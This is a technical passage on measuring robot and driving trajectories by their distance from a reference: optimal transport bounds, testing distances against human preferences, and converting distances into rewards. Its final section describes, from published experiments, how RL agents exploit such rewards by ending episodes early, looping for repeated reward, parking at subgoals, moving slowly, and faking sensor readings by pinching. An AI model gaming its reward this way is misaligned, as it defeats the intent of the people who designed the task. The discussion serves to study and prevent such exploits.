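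In one example, the state is a number between −1 and 1 that is multiplied by 1.15 at each step until it reaches either end, and the reward is the state itself. Runs that start at 0 and 0.01 are 1 apart after 33 steps. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.75$, the value of a starting state changes by at most 7.27 per unit change in that state, because 0.75 × 1.15 is less than 1. There is no such limit with $\gamma = 0.9$, because 0.9 × 1.15 is more than 1.

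For the same reason, closeness in an open-loop test is weaker evidence than closeness in a closed-loop one. Running the closed-loop test in a simulator adds a gap between the simulator and the road. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the same duality to bound this gap by a multiple of the OT distance between the simulated and real next states.

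### Ranking two imperfect runs

All these results compare a run with the reference. Suppose the reference is the best possible behavior, and define a run's loss as the reference's value minus the run's value. To choose between two imperfect runs, we also need to know the minimum loss at a given distance, but the OT bound gives only the maximum. If A's OT distance is 0.5 and B's is 1, A's loss is at most $0.5L$ and B's is at most $L$, but B may have no loss if its departures from the reference are harmless.

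A ranking therefore needs a lower bound too. For a run at distance $D$, suppose that

$$m D \le \text{loss} \le L D$$

where $m$ is the smallest loss per unit of distance. A is surely better than B only if A's largest possible loss is below B's smallest possible loss:

$$L D_A < m D_B, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad D_A < \frac{m}{L} D_B$$

With $m = 1$ and $L = 5$, A is guaranteed to be better only if B is more than five times as far from the reference. At distances of 0.5 and 1, A's loss is between 0.5 and 2.5 and B's is between 1 and 5, so either run could be better. If A's distance were 0.19, its loss would be at most 0.95, so A would certainly be better.

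A ranking without this guarantee can still be right most of the time. Suppose each run's loss per unit of distance is independent and log-uniform between 1 and 5. A run at distance 0.5 is then better than one at distance 1 about 84% of the time, but a run at distance 0.9 is better only about 56% of the time. Large differences in distance are much more informative than small ones, even when neither is conclusive.

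A better ground distance narrows the range between $m$ and $L$. If the loss at each moment is the straight-line gap with sideways errors counted four times as much, the loss per metre of plain distance varies from 1 to 4, depending on the direction of the error. If the ground distance uses the same weighting, the loss is always the same multiple of ADE, so ADE ranks every pair of runs correctly.

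Even without a lower bound, a distance can be used to set a pass mark. Suppose passengers rate the reference 8 out of 10 and accept anything above 6. If $L$ is 2 points per metre, every run with an OT distance below 1 m is acceptable. But $L$ is hard to find because it is the steepest change in rating over all pairs of states. An estimate from a sample of ratings may be too low.

### What breaks the assumptions

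**Collisions.** Near an obstacle, a shift of a few centimetres can greatly change the value of a moment. Suppose the value falls by 100 points between a clearance of 5 cm and contact. Then $L$ is at least 2,000 points per metre, and an ADE of 2 cm guarantees at best that the average value is within 40 points of the reference's. If any contact, however light, lowers the value by a fixed amount, $L$ is infinite.

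A separate collision check is more useful for such jumps than total variation, which measures how much of the two trajectories' weight is not in exactly the same states. Total variation can handle the jumps, but it also gives the maximum distance to a run that stays 1 cm to the side of the reference, because the two share no states. Maran and colleagues describe the same problem for policies with continuous actions.

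**Order and completion.** An average over moments doesn't depend on their order. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) gives the example of someone who wants dessert after the main course, a preference that no reward for single moments can express. One solution is to add memory to the state, such as whether the person has eaten the main course. The value of a moment can then depend on what came before, and the OT bound applies again if the ground distance accounts for the memory. Value can also jump when a task is completed. A robot that stops 1 cm before a door latches is very close to the reference, but the door is still open.

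**Outcomes after the end of a clip.** Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One ends just before the car crashes, and in the other the car escapes with a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards because the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

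To test this, they taught people the costs and rewards of a simulated delivery task, then collected 1,812 preferences between short clips from 50 of them. A model that summed the rewards in each clip had a prediction loss of 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A model based on regret, which also accounts for changes in the reward the van could still earn, had a loss of 0.57. This modest improvement supports the idea that people consider what could happen after a clip ends.

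The two models agree in a predictable environment when both runs start in the same state and finish the task. A five-second driving plan usually ends in the middle of a drive, so people may judge it partly by where it is heading. If the future value of the final state changes by at most $L'$ per metre, adding $L'$ times the final displacement error to the bound accounts for the difference in future value.

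**Harm in one direction.** Leaving a cyclist 1 m more room than the reference did may do no harm, while leaving 1 m less may be dangerous. The upper bound still holds, but $m$ is zero, so a larger distance may not mean any loss. If the ground cost counts only reductions in room, the same proof limits how much worse than the reference a run can be, as long as the ground cost covers every harmful change.

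**A reference that is not the best behavior.** The OT bound doesn't require a perfect reference, and Abbeel and Ng's expert doesn't have to be optimal either. A close run is nearly as good as the reference, but the reference may be far from what people want, as when they prefer a smoother motion than the one they demonstrated. With an OT distance of $D$, a run's value can be up to $LD$ above or below the reference's, so choosing the closest run can mean rejecting a better one.

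## Testing a distance against human judgments

The bounds above depend on how steeply people's ratings change from one state to another, which is hard to find out. It is usually easier to test a distance directly, by showing people two behaviors and checking whether they prefer the one closer to the reference. The test has five steps:

1. Sample situations like those in which the team will use the distance.
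2. Collect behaviors from several policies in each situation.
3. Show people pairs of behaviors from the same situation, without saying which policy produced them or whether one is the reference.
4. Compute how often people chose the behavior with the smaller distance.
5. Compare that figure with how often people agree with each other.

Some distances can be ruled out without recruiting raters. *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction* (Langerman, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares metrics with experts' preferences and also proposes "unit tests" that check whether a metric has certain desirable properties. The cart examples can serve as unit tests for trajectories. If order matters in a task, a distance that gives the reversed cart a perfect score fails the test.

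### Choosing the pairs

On most ordinary drives, all planners do nearly the same thing, so testers look for harder cases. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched for clips in which human drivers scored badly on a set of driving rules. Annotators judged the driving unreasonable in 15.3% of 33,577 two-second windows. A plan that copies one of these unreasonable recordings has zero distance from the reference, so a test on hard cases should include some pairs where the reference itself is one of the options.

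The test should include pairs in which neither path is the recording. In *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), each of the 1,166 test pairs consists of the path the human driver took and an alternative from a fixed collection. Choosing the path closer to the recording always selects the human path, because its distance is zero. The accuracy of this method is therefore the share of pairs in which the annotator preferred the human path, which was 912 of 1,166, or 78%. That figure doesn't show whether a plan 1 m from the recording is better than one 2 m away, which is what someone comparing two planners needs to know.

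Sun, Xie and colleagues later removed the pairs they considered ambiguous. They report that displacement error matched the preferred path in 608 of the remaining 862 pairs (70.53%). If the labels stayed the same, the annotator had preferred the human path in all 304 removed pairs. The filtering lowered displacement error's agreement with the annotator by about eight points, although the distance measure had not changed. Anyone who drops ambiguous pairs should report the result with and without them.

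*ReactDrive* (2026), which compares models that generate driving videos, hides the source of each behavior well. Its 34 raters did not know which model had made each video, and each pair of videos appeared in random left-right order. The raters completed 623 of 680 comparisons and answered separate questions about visual quality, the behavior of other road users, how well the car followed the requested action, and overall preference.

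Raters also have to be able to see what matters. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues showed 21 people short overhead animations of two possible paths. Nobody chose the path that hit a car, and one person chose the path that hit a pedestrian, but seven of 20 chose the path that hit a cyclist. The researchers suspect the cyclist was hard to see in the simplified animation.

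### Choices or ratings

Raters can easily choose between two behaviors, and they don't have to agree on what a score of 7 means. Song and colleagues criticize the numerical ratings in Waymo's dataset because the difference between a 7 and an 8 is unclear. But a choice between two behaviors doesn't show how strong the preference is, or whether both are bad. Comparing every pair of 30 behaviors also takes 435 choices, while scoring each one once takes only 30 ratings.

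The *FARPLS* study shows how reliable such choices are. Each of 42 people compared 105 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can, plus 10 repeated pairs. Half of the participants used a plain interface that showed the two videos side by side. The other half used an interface that also marked key moments such as collisions, pointed out unusual features and gave feedback on consistency.

| | Plain interface | Aided interface |
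|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labeling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

People with the plain interface spent about 12 seconds on each pair and, when shown a pair again, changed their answer about one time in five. Their confidence was not significantly lower than the other group's, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence. In later interviews, 14 of the 21 said they had not considered contact force, and 18 said they had not considered power usage. In an earlier round of interviews, people complained of fatigue after only 36 pairs.

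The aided interface may also have changed what people preferred. Someone who would otherwise ignore power usage may give it weight after seeing it on a chart. A tester who wants to know what ordinary users prefer should probably help raters replay the important moments without highlighting the quantities that the distance measures.

The study had no group that gave numerical ratings, so it doesn't show whether choices are better than ratings. There is some evidence for a compromise between the two. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues let people use a slider to show how much they preferred one of two robot trajectories. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a user study with 120 trajectories in which a reward learned from slider answers predicted held-out answers better than one learned from pairwise comparisons.

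These studies used the answers to learn a reward, but a tester only needs to check a distance. Pairwise choices are a sensible default for this check, with an "about equal" option and a separate question about whether each behavior is acceptable.

### Measures of agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the behavior with the smaller distance is the one people chose. Guessing gives 50%. Testers usually leave out pairs that people consider equal, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) does for machine translation. When both behaviors have the same distance, which often happens with dynamic time warping, it is fair to count the pair as half a match, as Pohl and colleagues do.

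When people have ranked all $n$ behaviors in a situation, Kendall's tau compares their ranking with the order by distance. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ are in opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for guessing. It equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so the two measures give the same information.

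Top-1 accuracy is the share of situations in which the closest behavior is the one people like best. It can disagree with the other two measures. Suppose people rank five plans from A (best) to E (worst), and two distances order them differently:

| Order by distance | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Finds the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 90% | 0.8 | No |
| A, E, D, C, B | 40% | −0.2 | Yes |

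Top-1 accuracy matters most if a robot will generate several plans and carry out the one closest to the reference. Guessing would be right 20% of the time with five plans and 50% of the time with two, so a top-1 accuracy of 45% with five plans can be better evidence than a pairwise accuracy of 55%.

These measures are best computed within each situation and then averaged, as *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) does for each question put to a language model. Pooling all the plans would compare a plan that is 3 m off on a highway with one that is 50 cm off in a car park, even though nobody has to choose between them.

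### How many pairs

If a distance matches people's choices in a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a distance matches human judgments on 70% of 100 pairs, the margin of error is 9 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. With 400 pairs, the margin falls to 4.5 points.

Several people's votes on the same pair are not independent. Pohl and colleagues collected 146 votes, and 124 of them (84.9%) agreed with a rule that ranks paths by safety, then by how close they end to the target, then by length. The votes covered only seven pairs, on which agreement ranged from 65% to 100%. Treating the seven results as the sample gives a margin of error of about 14 points, compared with about 6 if all the votes were independent. A tester with 400 votes to collect learns more about a distance from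 one vote on each of 400 pairs than from 20 votes on each of 20 pairs, though measuring how often people agree with each other requires several raters on some pairs.

Comparing two distances on the same pairs requires a different calculation, because only the pairs they rank differently matter. Suppose one distance matches people's judgments on 74% of 400 pairs and another on 70%. If they rank 60 pairs differently, the better one matches people on 38 of those and the other on 22, which is just significant (p ≈ 0.04). If they rank 160 pairs differently, the same four-point lead comes from a split of 88 to 72, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2).

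Many benchmarks are too small for such comparisons. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) tested whether benchmarks of human ratings could separate the eight best-ranked metrics. On two test sets, at least one of the usual agreement measures could not separate the two metrics in any of the 28 pairs.

A distance that is too unreliable to replace raters can still reduce the number of ratings a team needs to compare two policies. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine a few human ratings with many automatic scores. Let $Z_j$ be the difference between the two policies' human ratings in situation $j$, and $F_j$ the difference between their automatic scores. With $L$ rated situations and an average score difference $\bar{F}$ over the unrated ones, the estimate of the true difference is

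$$\hat{\delta} = \lambda \bar{F} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(Z_j - \lambda F_j\right)$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the errors in the scores cancel out on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the scores are biased. With the best $\lambda$ and many more unrated situations than rated ones, the share of ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between $Z$ and $F$. A correlation of 0.5 would let a team rate 300 situations instead of 400.

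### The most a distance can score

Even a perfect measure can't match every answer, because raters make mistakes. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability $e$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

A perfect measure matches one rater whenever that rater is right. Solving for $1-e$ gives

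$$1 - e = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If two raters agree on 80% of pairs, even a perfect measure would match a single rater only about 89% of the time. It would match the majority of three such raters about 96% of the time, so using several raters raises the highest agreement a measure can reach.

The same formula applies to one person's repeated answers. In the *FARPLS* study, answers given with the plain interface were 79% consistent. At that rate, a measure that perfectly captured a person's settled preferences would match about 88% of their answers.

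In practice the ceiling may be lower, because disagreement tends to concentrate on certain pairs. Suppose everyone agrees on 60% of the pairs and picks at random on the rest. Two raters still agree 80% of the time, but no measure can match a rater on more than 80% of the pairs, so an accuracy of 78% would be close to the maximum. A single annotator, one of the researchers, labeled DriveCritic's test set, so its results can't be compared with such a ceiling.

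Two recent methods don't require an estimate of the ceiling. Both were designed to test whether a language model can replace human raters, but they should also work for distances, since a distance also produces a result for each pair.

The test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the automatic judge agrees with the remaining raters about as well as the omitted rater does. The judge passes if this holds for at least half the raters, after allowing for chance and for the higher cost of human raters. The method needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, and the same people must rate all the items.

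*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement for the same raters across items. The method repeatedly draws at least three human answers for each item, replaces one with the automatic judge's answer and computes how much the agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if disagreement grows by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. About 100 items are often enough. Under the default instructions, 18 language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset.

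Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass the test even if its judgments differ from those of a smaller group of raters. A distance might match the judgments of most passengers but not those of passengers who get carsick easily. If this difference matters, the tester can run the test separately for each group.

### Why one policy is not enough

A distance can rank all of one policy's behaviors correctly and still compare two policies incorrectly. Suppose two driving policies each produce three plans for the same scene. One departs from the reference only by driving more slowly, and each metre of distance lowers passengers' ratings by 1 point. The other departs only by moving sideways, and each metre lowers ratings by 4 points.

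| Planner | Distances from the reference | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.5, 3 and 3.5 m | 2.5, 3 and 3.5 |
| Sideways | 1, 1.5 and 2 m | 4, 6 and 8 |

The closer plan is better in every pair from the same planner and worse in all nine pairs from different planners, so pairwise accuracy is 100% within planners, 0% between them and 40% overall. The contrast is less extreme with real planners, but Sun, Zheng and colleagues also found that displacement tracked added threats less well across planners than within one.

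A test should therefore report results separately for pairs from the same policy and pairs from different policies. If the team will use the distance to rank whole policies, the test also needs enough policies. A distance that ranks four policies at random will get the full order right one time in 24, however many scenes each policy has driven.

Results can also vary between situations. DriveCritic's annotator preferred the human path in 91.7% of pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, but in only 60.4% of pairs that differed mainly in progress. The overall figure of 78% therefore depends on the mix of scenes.

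The size of the difference between two plans' distances matters for a similar reason. Suppose a distance is right for 95% of pairs in which one plan is much closer to the reference, and for 55% of pairs in which the two distances are nearly equal. It will be right for 75% of pairs in a test with equal numbers of both, but a team choosing between two strong planners will mostly face the close pairs. *gec-metrics* (2025), a software library for evaluating grammar correction, also groups pairs, but by how far apart people ranked them. This shows whether a metric's mistakes are on near-ties or on pairs that people ranked far apart, a distinction that pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau ignore.

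Each group needs enough pairs of its own, because even with 100 pairs, the margin of error at 70% agreement is about 9 points. The tester should choose the groups before seeing the results, because with enough groups a distance will look good in some of them by chance.

### Testing again after selection

A distance that passes all these tests can still become less reliable once a team uses it to choose behaviors. Suppose a behavior's score, such as its closeness to the reference, is the sum of its true value to people and an independent error, both standard normal. Of two randomly chosen behaviors, the one with the higher score is better 75% of the time.

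Now a team generates 1,000 behaviors and picks the one with the best score. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average, and the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the best score is about 4.6 on average. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of that score is value and half is error:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \sqrt{2} \times 3.24 \approx 2.3$$

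Of the 1,000 behaviors, the one with the highest value has an expected value of 3.2. Selecting by score is far better than picking at random, which gives an expected value of 0, but the selected behavior's score is about twice its value. The score is also less useful among the ten behaviors with the best scores. If two of them are picked at random, the one with the higher score is better only about 59% of the time.

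The result is much worse if a few behaviors have large errors. Suppose that for 10 of the 1,000 behaviors, the error has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. One of those ten will nearly always have the best score, mostly because of its error, and the expected value of the selected behavior falls from 2.3 to about 0.2. But accuracy on random pairs falls only from 75% to 74.6%, a change too small to detect by testing a few hundred pairs.

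A test on selected behaviors easily detects the large errors. In each of 50 situations, the team picks the behavior with the best score out of 1,000, pairs it with a random one and asks people which they prefer. People will choose the selected behavior about 97% of the time if all the errors are ordinary, but only about 55% of the time if the ten large errors are present.

Training on a distance needs the same check because it is a stronger form of selection. Sun, Xie and colleagues say that one way to validate a driving metric is to use it as a reward or for model selection, but they consider this costly and often impractical, and they leave training with their own metric to future work. Asking people to compare plans costs less than putting a policy on the road. A team can save copies of the policy during training and have people compare the latest with earlier ones, without telling them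 which is which. If the distance keeps falling but people no longer prefer the newer behavior, the distance is no longer a useful guide for that policy.

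## Using the distance as a reward, and how agents exploit it

A distance is one number for a whole trajectory, which is enough to rank finished behaviors. But a reinforcement learning algorithm usually works better with a reward at every step, so training on a distance requires deciding how to divide it among the steps. That decision affects what the agent learns.

### From one distance to a reward at each step

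Optimal transport (OT) offers a natural way to divide the distance. The best transport plan $\mu^*$ specifies how much of moment $t$ of the run goes to each moment $j$ of the reference, so each moment can pay for its own share of the cost:

$$r_t = -\sum_j \mu^*_{t,j}\, C_{t,j}$$

where $C_{t,j}$ is the ground distance. The rewards add up to minus the OT distance. *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (2023) uses this rule and, when there are several recordings, matches each run with the nearest one. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why OT is attractive early in training, when the agent and the expert visit few of the same states. Measures that depend on such overlap give a weak or unstable signal, but OT still reflects how far apart the states are.

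The unfinished cart in the corridor shows how the rule works. Its positions are (0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2), the reference's are (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4), and the OT distance is 0.83. The first two moments match the reference and get a reward of 0. The four moments at 2 m are matched to the reference's 2, 3, 4 and 4 m, at a total cost of 5/6. Because the four states are identical, many plans have this same total cost but divide it differently among the moments. A slightly smoothed plan divides it evenly, so each of the four moments gets a reward of about −0.21.

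The third moment therefore earns −0.21, although the cart was exactly on schedule then. If the cart had driven on to the door, the same moment would have earned 0. Dong and colleagues point out that OT can give identical steps different rewards because each reward depends on the whole run. This makes the reward hard to predict from the current state alone, so Huey and colleagues also gave their agents the fraction of the episode that had passed.

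The same formula works with dynamic time warping (DTW) if one replaces the transport plan with the best alignment. Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics*, used a different conversion to train simulated animals that pursue a target. Their agents earn 1 for touching the target and pay a penalty at each step:

$$R_t = R_t^{\text{touch}} - \alpha \min_j D_{t,j}$$

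Here $D$ is the DTW table and $\alpha$ is a weight, so the penalty depends on the smallest entry in the table's row for that moment.

For the spike run, the smallest entries in each row are 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 and 3. The cart overshoots only once but is penalized in each of the last three seconds, for a total of 9, although its DTW distance is 3. For the unfinished run, every row contains a zero, so the cart is not penalized for stopping halfway. Its only incentive to continue is the reward for touching the target.

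The penalty's weight also needs care, because DTW totals grow with the length of a run. In their initial training, Fujii and colleagues set the weight, $\alpha$, to 10 for silkmoths but to 0.5 for flies and newts, whose DTW distances were larger. The penalty reproduced episode durations better for newts, but worse for flies, than a method that also trains the agent to copy recorded actions. The two methods did not differ reliably for silkmoths.

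### When it pays to stop and when it pays to linger

Minus a distance is never positive. If every step costs something, an agent can save by ending the episode.

Suppose a delivery cart has $n$ seconds left and, if it keeps driving, will average $\bar{d}$ metres from the reference. Each second it earns $c - d$, where $d$ is its current distance from the reference and $c$ is a constant. Driving for the remaining time earns $n(c - \bar{d})$, while crashing into a wall ends the episode and earns 0 from then on. With $c = 0$, 10 seconds left and an average distance of 0.5 m, driving earns −5, so crashing gives the higher reward.

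With $c = 1$, driving on earns 5 and the cart has no reason to crash. But if reaching the door ends the episode, the cart earns more by staying just short of it. The constant doesn't change the ranking of runs when all episodes have the same length, but it can matter more than the distance when the length depends on the agent's actions.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied this termination effect in a related kind of training. A neural network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent gets a higher reward for actions that look like the expert's. If $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, two common rewards are $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and $\log D$, which is always negative.

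They illustrate the effect with three states: a start, a middle and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes straight from start to middle to goal, but an agent in the middle can also step back to the start. With the positive reward, the step from start to middle earns about 0.30, the step to the goal earns 0.48 and the step back earns almost nothing. Each step's reward counts for 1% less than the previous step's.

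The expert's route earns 0.77. An agent that steps back once before going to the goal earns 1.06, because it collects the reward for the first step twice. If it kept going back and forth forever, it would earn about 15. The expert never steps back, but the agent isn't penalized for doing so and can then earn another reward.

The sign of the reward can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, with a discriminator fixed at 0.5 for every action. The reward was therefore a positive constant with no information about the expert. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying up longer earns more in this task.

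The same positive reward failed completely when a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. Agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert, because early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes their clumsy actions from the expert's.

Their remedy is to treat whatever follows the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, ending there becomes valuable. A team using a distance can similarly keep scoring the agent where it stopped. A cart that crashes 3 m from the door then loses 3 points for every second that the reference is at the door.

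OT computed over a complete run already does part of this, because the run has to cover the whole reference. A cart that drives from 0 to 1 m and then ends the episode has an OT distance of 1.83, compared with 0.83 for the cart that stops halfway without ending the episode. A reward that only measures the distance to the nearest reference state gives both carts a perfect score.

Another option is a large penalty for unwanted endings. The mobile robot in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* loses 10 points per step when a user gives all the adjustable weight to efficiency. It takes five steps a second and needs about 17 seconds to reach its goal, so it loses around 865 points per trip. The penalty for a collision is 1,000 points, and the robot also forfeits the reward for approaching the goal, so it would lose more by crashing to save time than by finishing the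 trip.

### Doing the right things in the wrong order

Even when all episodes have the same length, an agent can exploit the way a distance matches moments in its behavior to moments in the reference. Optimal transport (OT), for example, ignores their order. In a counterexample by Huey and colleagues, an agent that has to visit several places on a small grid clockwise gets the same reward for going counterclockwise.

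In practice the problem is usually less clear-cut than a complete reversal. In *See to Touch*, Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a real four-fingered robot hand on tasks such as unstacking bowls and opening a mint box. The hand started by replaying one recorded demonstration, then learned corrections during up to 30 minutes of practice. The reward was how closely camera images from its attempt matched those from the demonstration, as measured by OT.

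When the reward included every frame, OT matched early frames of the robot's attempt with late frames of the demonstration, and the reverse. A failed attempt could therefore score well. The researchers then matched only the last 10 frames of each attempt with the demonstration's final frame:

| Task | Successes in 10 attempts, all frames | Successes in 10 attempts, final frame only |
|---|---|---|
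| Bowl unstacking | 4 | 9 |
| Peg insertion | 5 | 8 |
| Sponge flipping | 6 | 8 |
| Mint box opening | 0 | 7 |
| Plier picking | 3 | 7 |
| Eraser turning | 0 | 5 |

A reward based on the final frame alone raised the number of successes from 18 to 44 out of 60. This reward doesn't measure how the hand gets there. It probably worked because the replayed demonstration already supplied a reasonable route, so the agent only had to correct it. An agent without a demonstration to start from could reach the final frame in ways nobody wants, for instance by knocking over objects on the way to the bowl.

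The same experiments show that adding a measurement can give an agent a new way to exploit the reward. Guzey and colleagues tried adding the hand's touch sensors to the reward for tasks that depend on grip. The hand succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts, and training could end in behaviors such as pinching the fingers together, which produces sensor readings much like those from picking up a thin object. Touch still helped as an input to the policy when the reward used only images.

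### Stopping halfway

DTW takes order into account, but it also tolerates waiting, so an agent can exploit it by stopping at an intermediate subgoal instead of continuing to the end.

Parking doesn't necessarily give a large DTW distance, even though DTW always pairs the last moments of the two trajectories. Suppose a cart drives at 1 m per second to a door 10 m away, and its position is recorded every second, but the reference video has only three frames, at 0, 5 and 10 m. A cart that drives all the way passes through positions that the video doesn't contain, such as 7 m, and each adds its gap from the nearest frame to the distance. These gaps are 1, 2, 2 and 1 m between each pair of neighboring frames, so the DTW total is 12 m.

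Another cart drives to 5 m and stays there for the remaining five seconds. It adds 6 to its distance in the first half, nothing while it waits, and 5 at the last moment, when DTW pairs it with the door. The total is 11, which is lower than the total for finishing the delivery, so stopping halfway gets a higher reward. In the grid example by Huey and colleagues, the agent that gets stuck at the second subgoal receives the same reward as the one that completes the task.

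Discounting makes parking even more attractive. In the robot arm experiments, each step's reward counts for 10% less than the previous step's, and an episode lasts 125 or 175 steps. A penalty 50 steps away therefore counts for only about 0.5% of its full value. A parked robot can collect perfect rewards for most of the episode, and the penalty at the end hardly affects its earlier decisions.

### Moving too slowly to finish

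*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) introduced TemporalOT. Its time mask prevents most reversals but causes problems when the agent and the demonstrator work at different speeds.

Suppose the reference video shows a cart waiting at the start for four seconds and then, after a cut, standing at the door. Its positions are (0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4). A cart that sets off right away, with positions (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4), is on average 1 m from the reference. A slow cart, with positions (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2), is on average 0.83 m away, although it never reaches the door. Both carts' positions are in increasing order, so these distances are the same with any mask.

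A pause or a cut in the recording can therefore teach an agent to be slow. The counterexample by Huey and colleagues has the same structure. The demonstrator can cross several squares of the grid in one step, but the agent can cross only one. An agent that spends two steps at each of the early subgoals and runs out of time earns more reward than one that moves steadily and finishes.

### Rewarding progress in order

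Huey and colleagues designed a reward called ORCA, short for ordered coverage alignment, to avoid all three problems. It estimates the probability that the agent has covered every frame of the reference in the right order. The first step is to turn each ground distance into a score between 0 and 1:

$$P_{t,j} = e^{-\lambda\, d(x_t,\, y_j)}$$

where $\lambda$, which they call the temperature, controls how quickly the score falls with distance. Let $K_{t,j}$ be the estimated probability that the agent has covered the first $j$ frames in order by time $t$. Then

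$$K_{t,j} = \max\left(K_{t-1,j},\; K_{t,j-1}\, P_{t,j}\right)$$

The first term keeps the coverage that the agent had already achieved. The second multiplies its coverage of the earlier frames by how well it matches frame $j$ now. For the first frame, $K_{t,1}$ is simply the best match so far. With $m$ frames in the reference, the reward at time $t$ is

$$r_t = K_{t,m-1}\, P_{t,m}$$

The last factor depends only on the agent's current state, so it has to stay at the end of the task to keep earning. With $\lambda = 1$, the four carts earn these rewards at the last step:

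| Run | Last-step ORCA reward | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Late | $1$ | 1 |
| Spike | $e^{-1}$ | 0.37 |
| Unfinished | $e^{-5}$ | 0.007 |
| Reversed | $e^{-10}$ | 0.00005 |

The late cart covers every frame exactly. The spike cart never comes closer than 1 m to the reference's position at 3 m, so it incurs a penalty factor of $e^{-1}$. The unfinished cart misses the last three frames by 1, 2 and 2 m. The reversed cart visits every position but can't cover them in order.

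ORCA also rewards promptness. Over the whole run, an exact copy of the reference earns about 2.14 and the late cart about 1.14, because the copy spends one more second at the door. The incentive to be prompt works only if the episode continues after the agent reaches the door. If the episode ended there, a cart waiting at 3 m would earn about 0.14 per second, and after eight seconds it would have more than the single point for arriving.

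### What agents learned from each reward

To compare the rewards, Huey and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a door or pushing a bottle with a stick. The reward for each task came from a single video. They kept the first fifth at its original speed and sped up the rest by a factor of five to ten.

The first fifth of the task therefore fills between 56% and 71% of the altered video. OT and TemporalOT weight every frame equally, so they favor an agent that spends more than half its time on that part.

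All the rewards used the same neural network to compare images, although the policies had access to the exact positions of the robot and the objects. A simple baseline tracked the next subgoal and moved on to the following one once the match exceeded a threshold. Each policy's score was the number of steps in which the task was complete, divided by the expert's number. Finishing sooner therefore earns a higher score, and a policy that finishes sooner than the expert can score above 1.

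| Reward | Average result over ten tasks |
|---|---|
| DTW | 0.01 |
| OT | 0.04 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 |
| Threshold | 0.16 |
| ORCA | 0.50 |

The simple threshold rule beat all three matching distances, which suggests that tracking progress matters more here than a sophisticated matching rule. ORCA did far better on average, scoring at least 0.62 on five tasks, including 1.25 for pushing the bottle, but it scored at most 0.04 on three others. On one of those three, pushing a small cylinder, the distance between images was especially noisy.

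These results measure task success rather than preference. A robot that slams the door shut can score higher than one that closes it gently, because it completes the task sooner. The distinction matters less for the failures, because hardly anyone wants a robot that never opens the door.

Agents can exploit ORCA too. In the bottle task, an agent trained on ORCA from the start pushed the bottle directly and never picked up the stick. The best version of the method trained agents with TemporalOT for half the steps, then switched to ORCA. With normally timed videos, it averaged 0.57, compared with 0.33 for agents trained on ORCA from the start.

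The arm started close to the stick, so it got partial credit for the frames that showed the grasp. Suppose there are five such frames and the arm misses each by a distance of 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, skipping the grasp multiplies all later rewards by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. An agent that skips the grasp and reaches the bottle quickly may get more reward than one that spends much of the episode learning to grasp. A missing grasp is a small visual difference, so it adds little to the ground distance, although the task requires the grasp.

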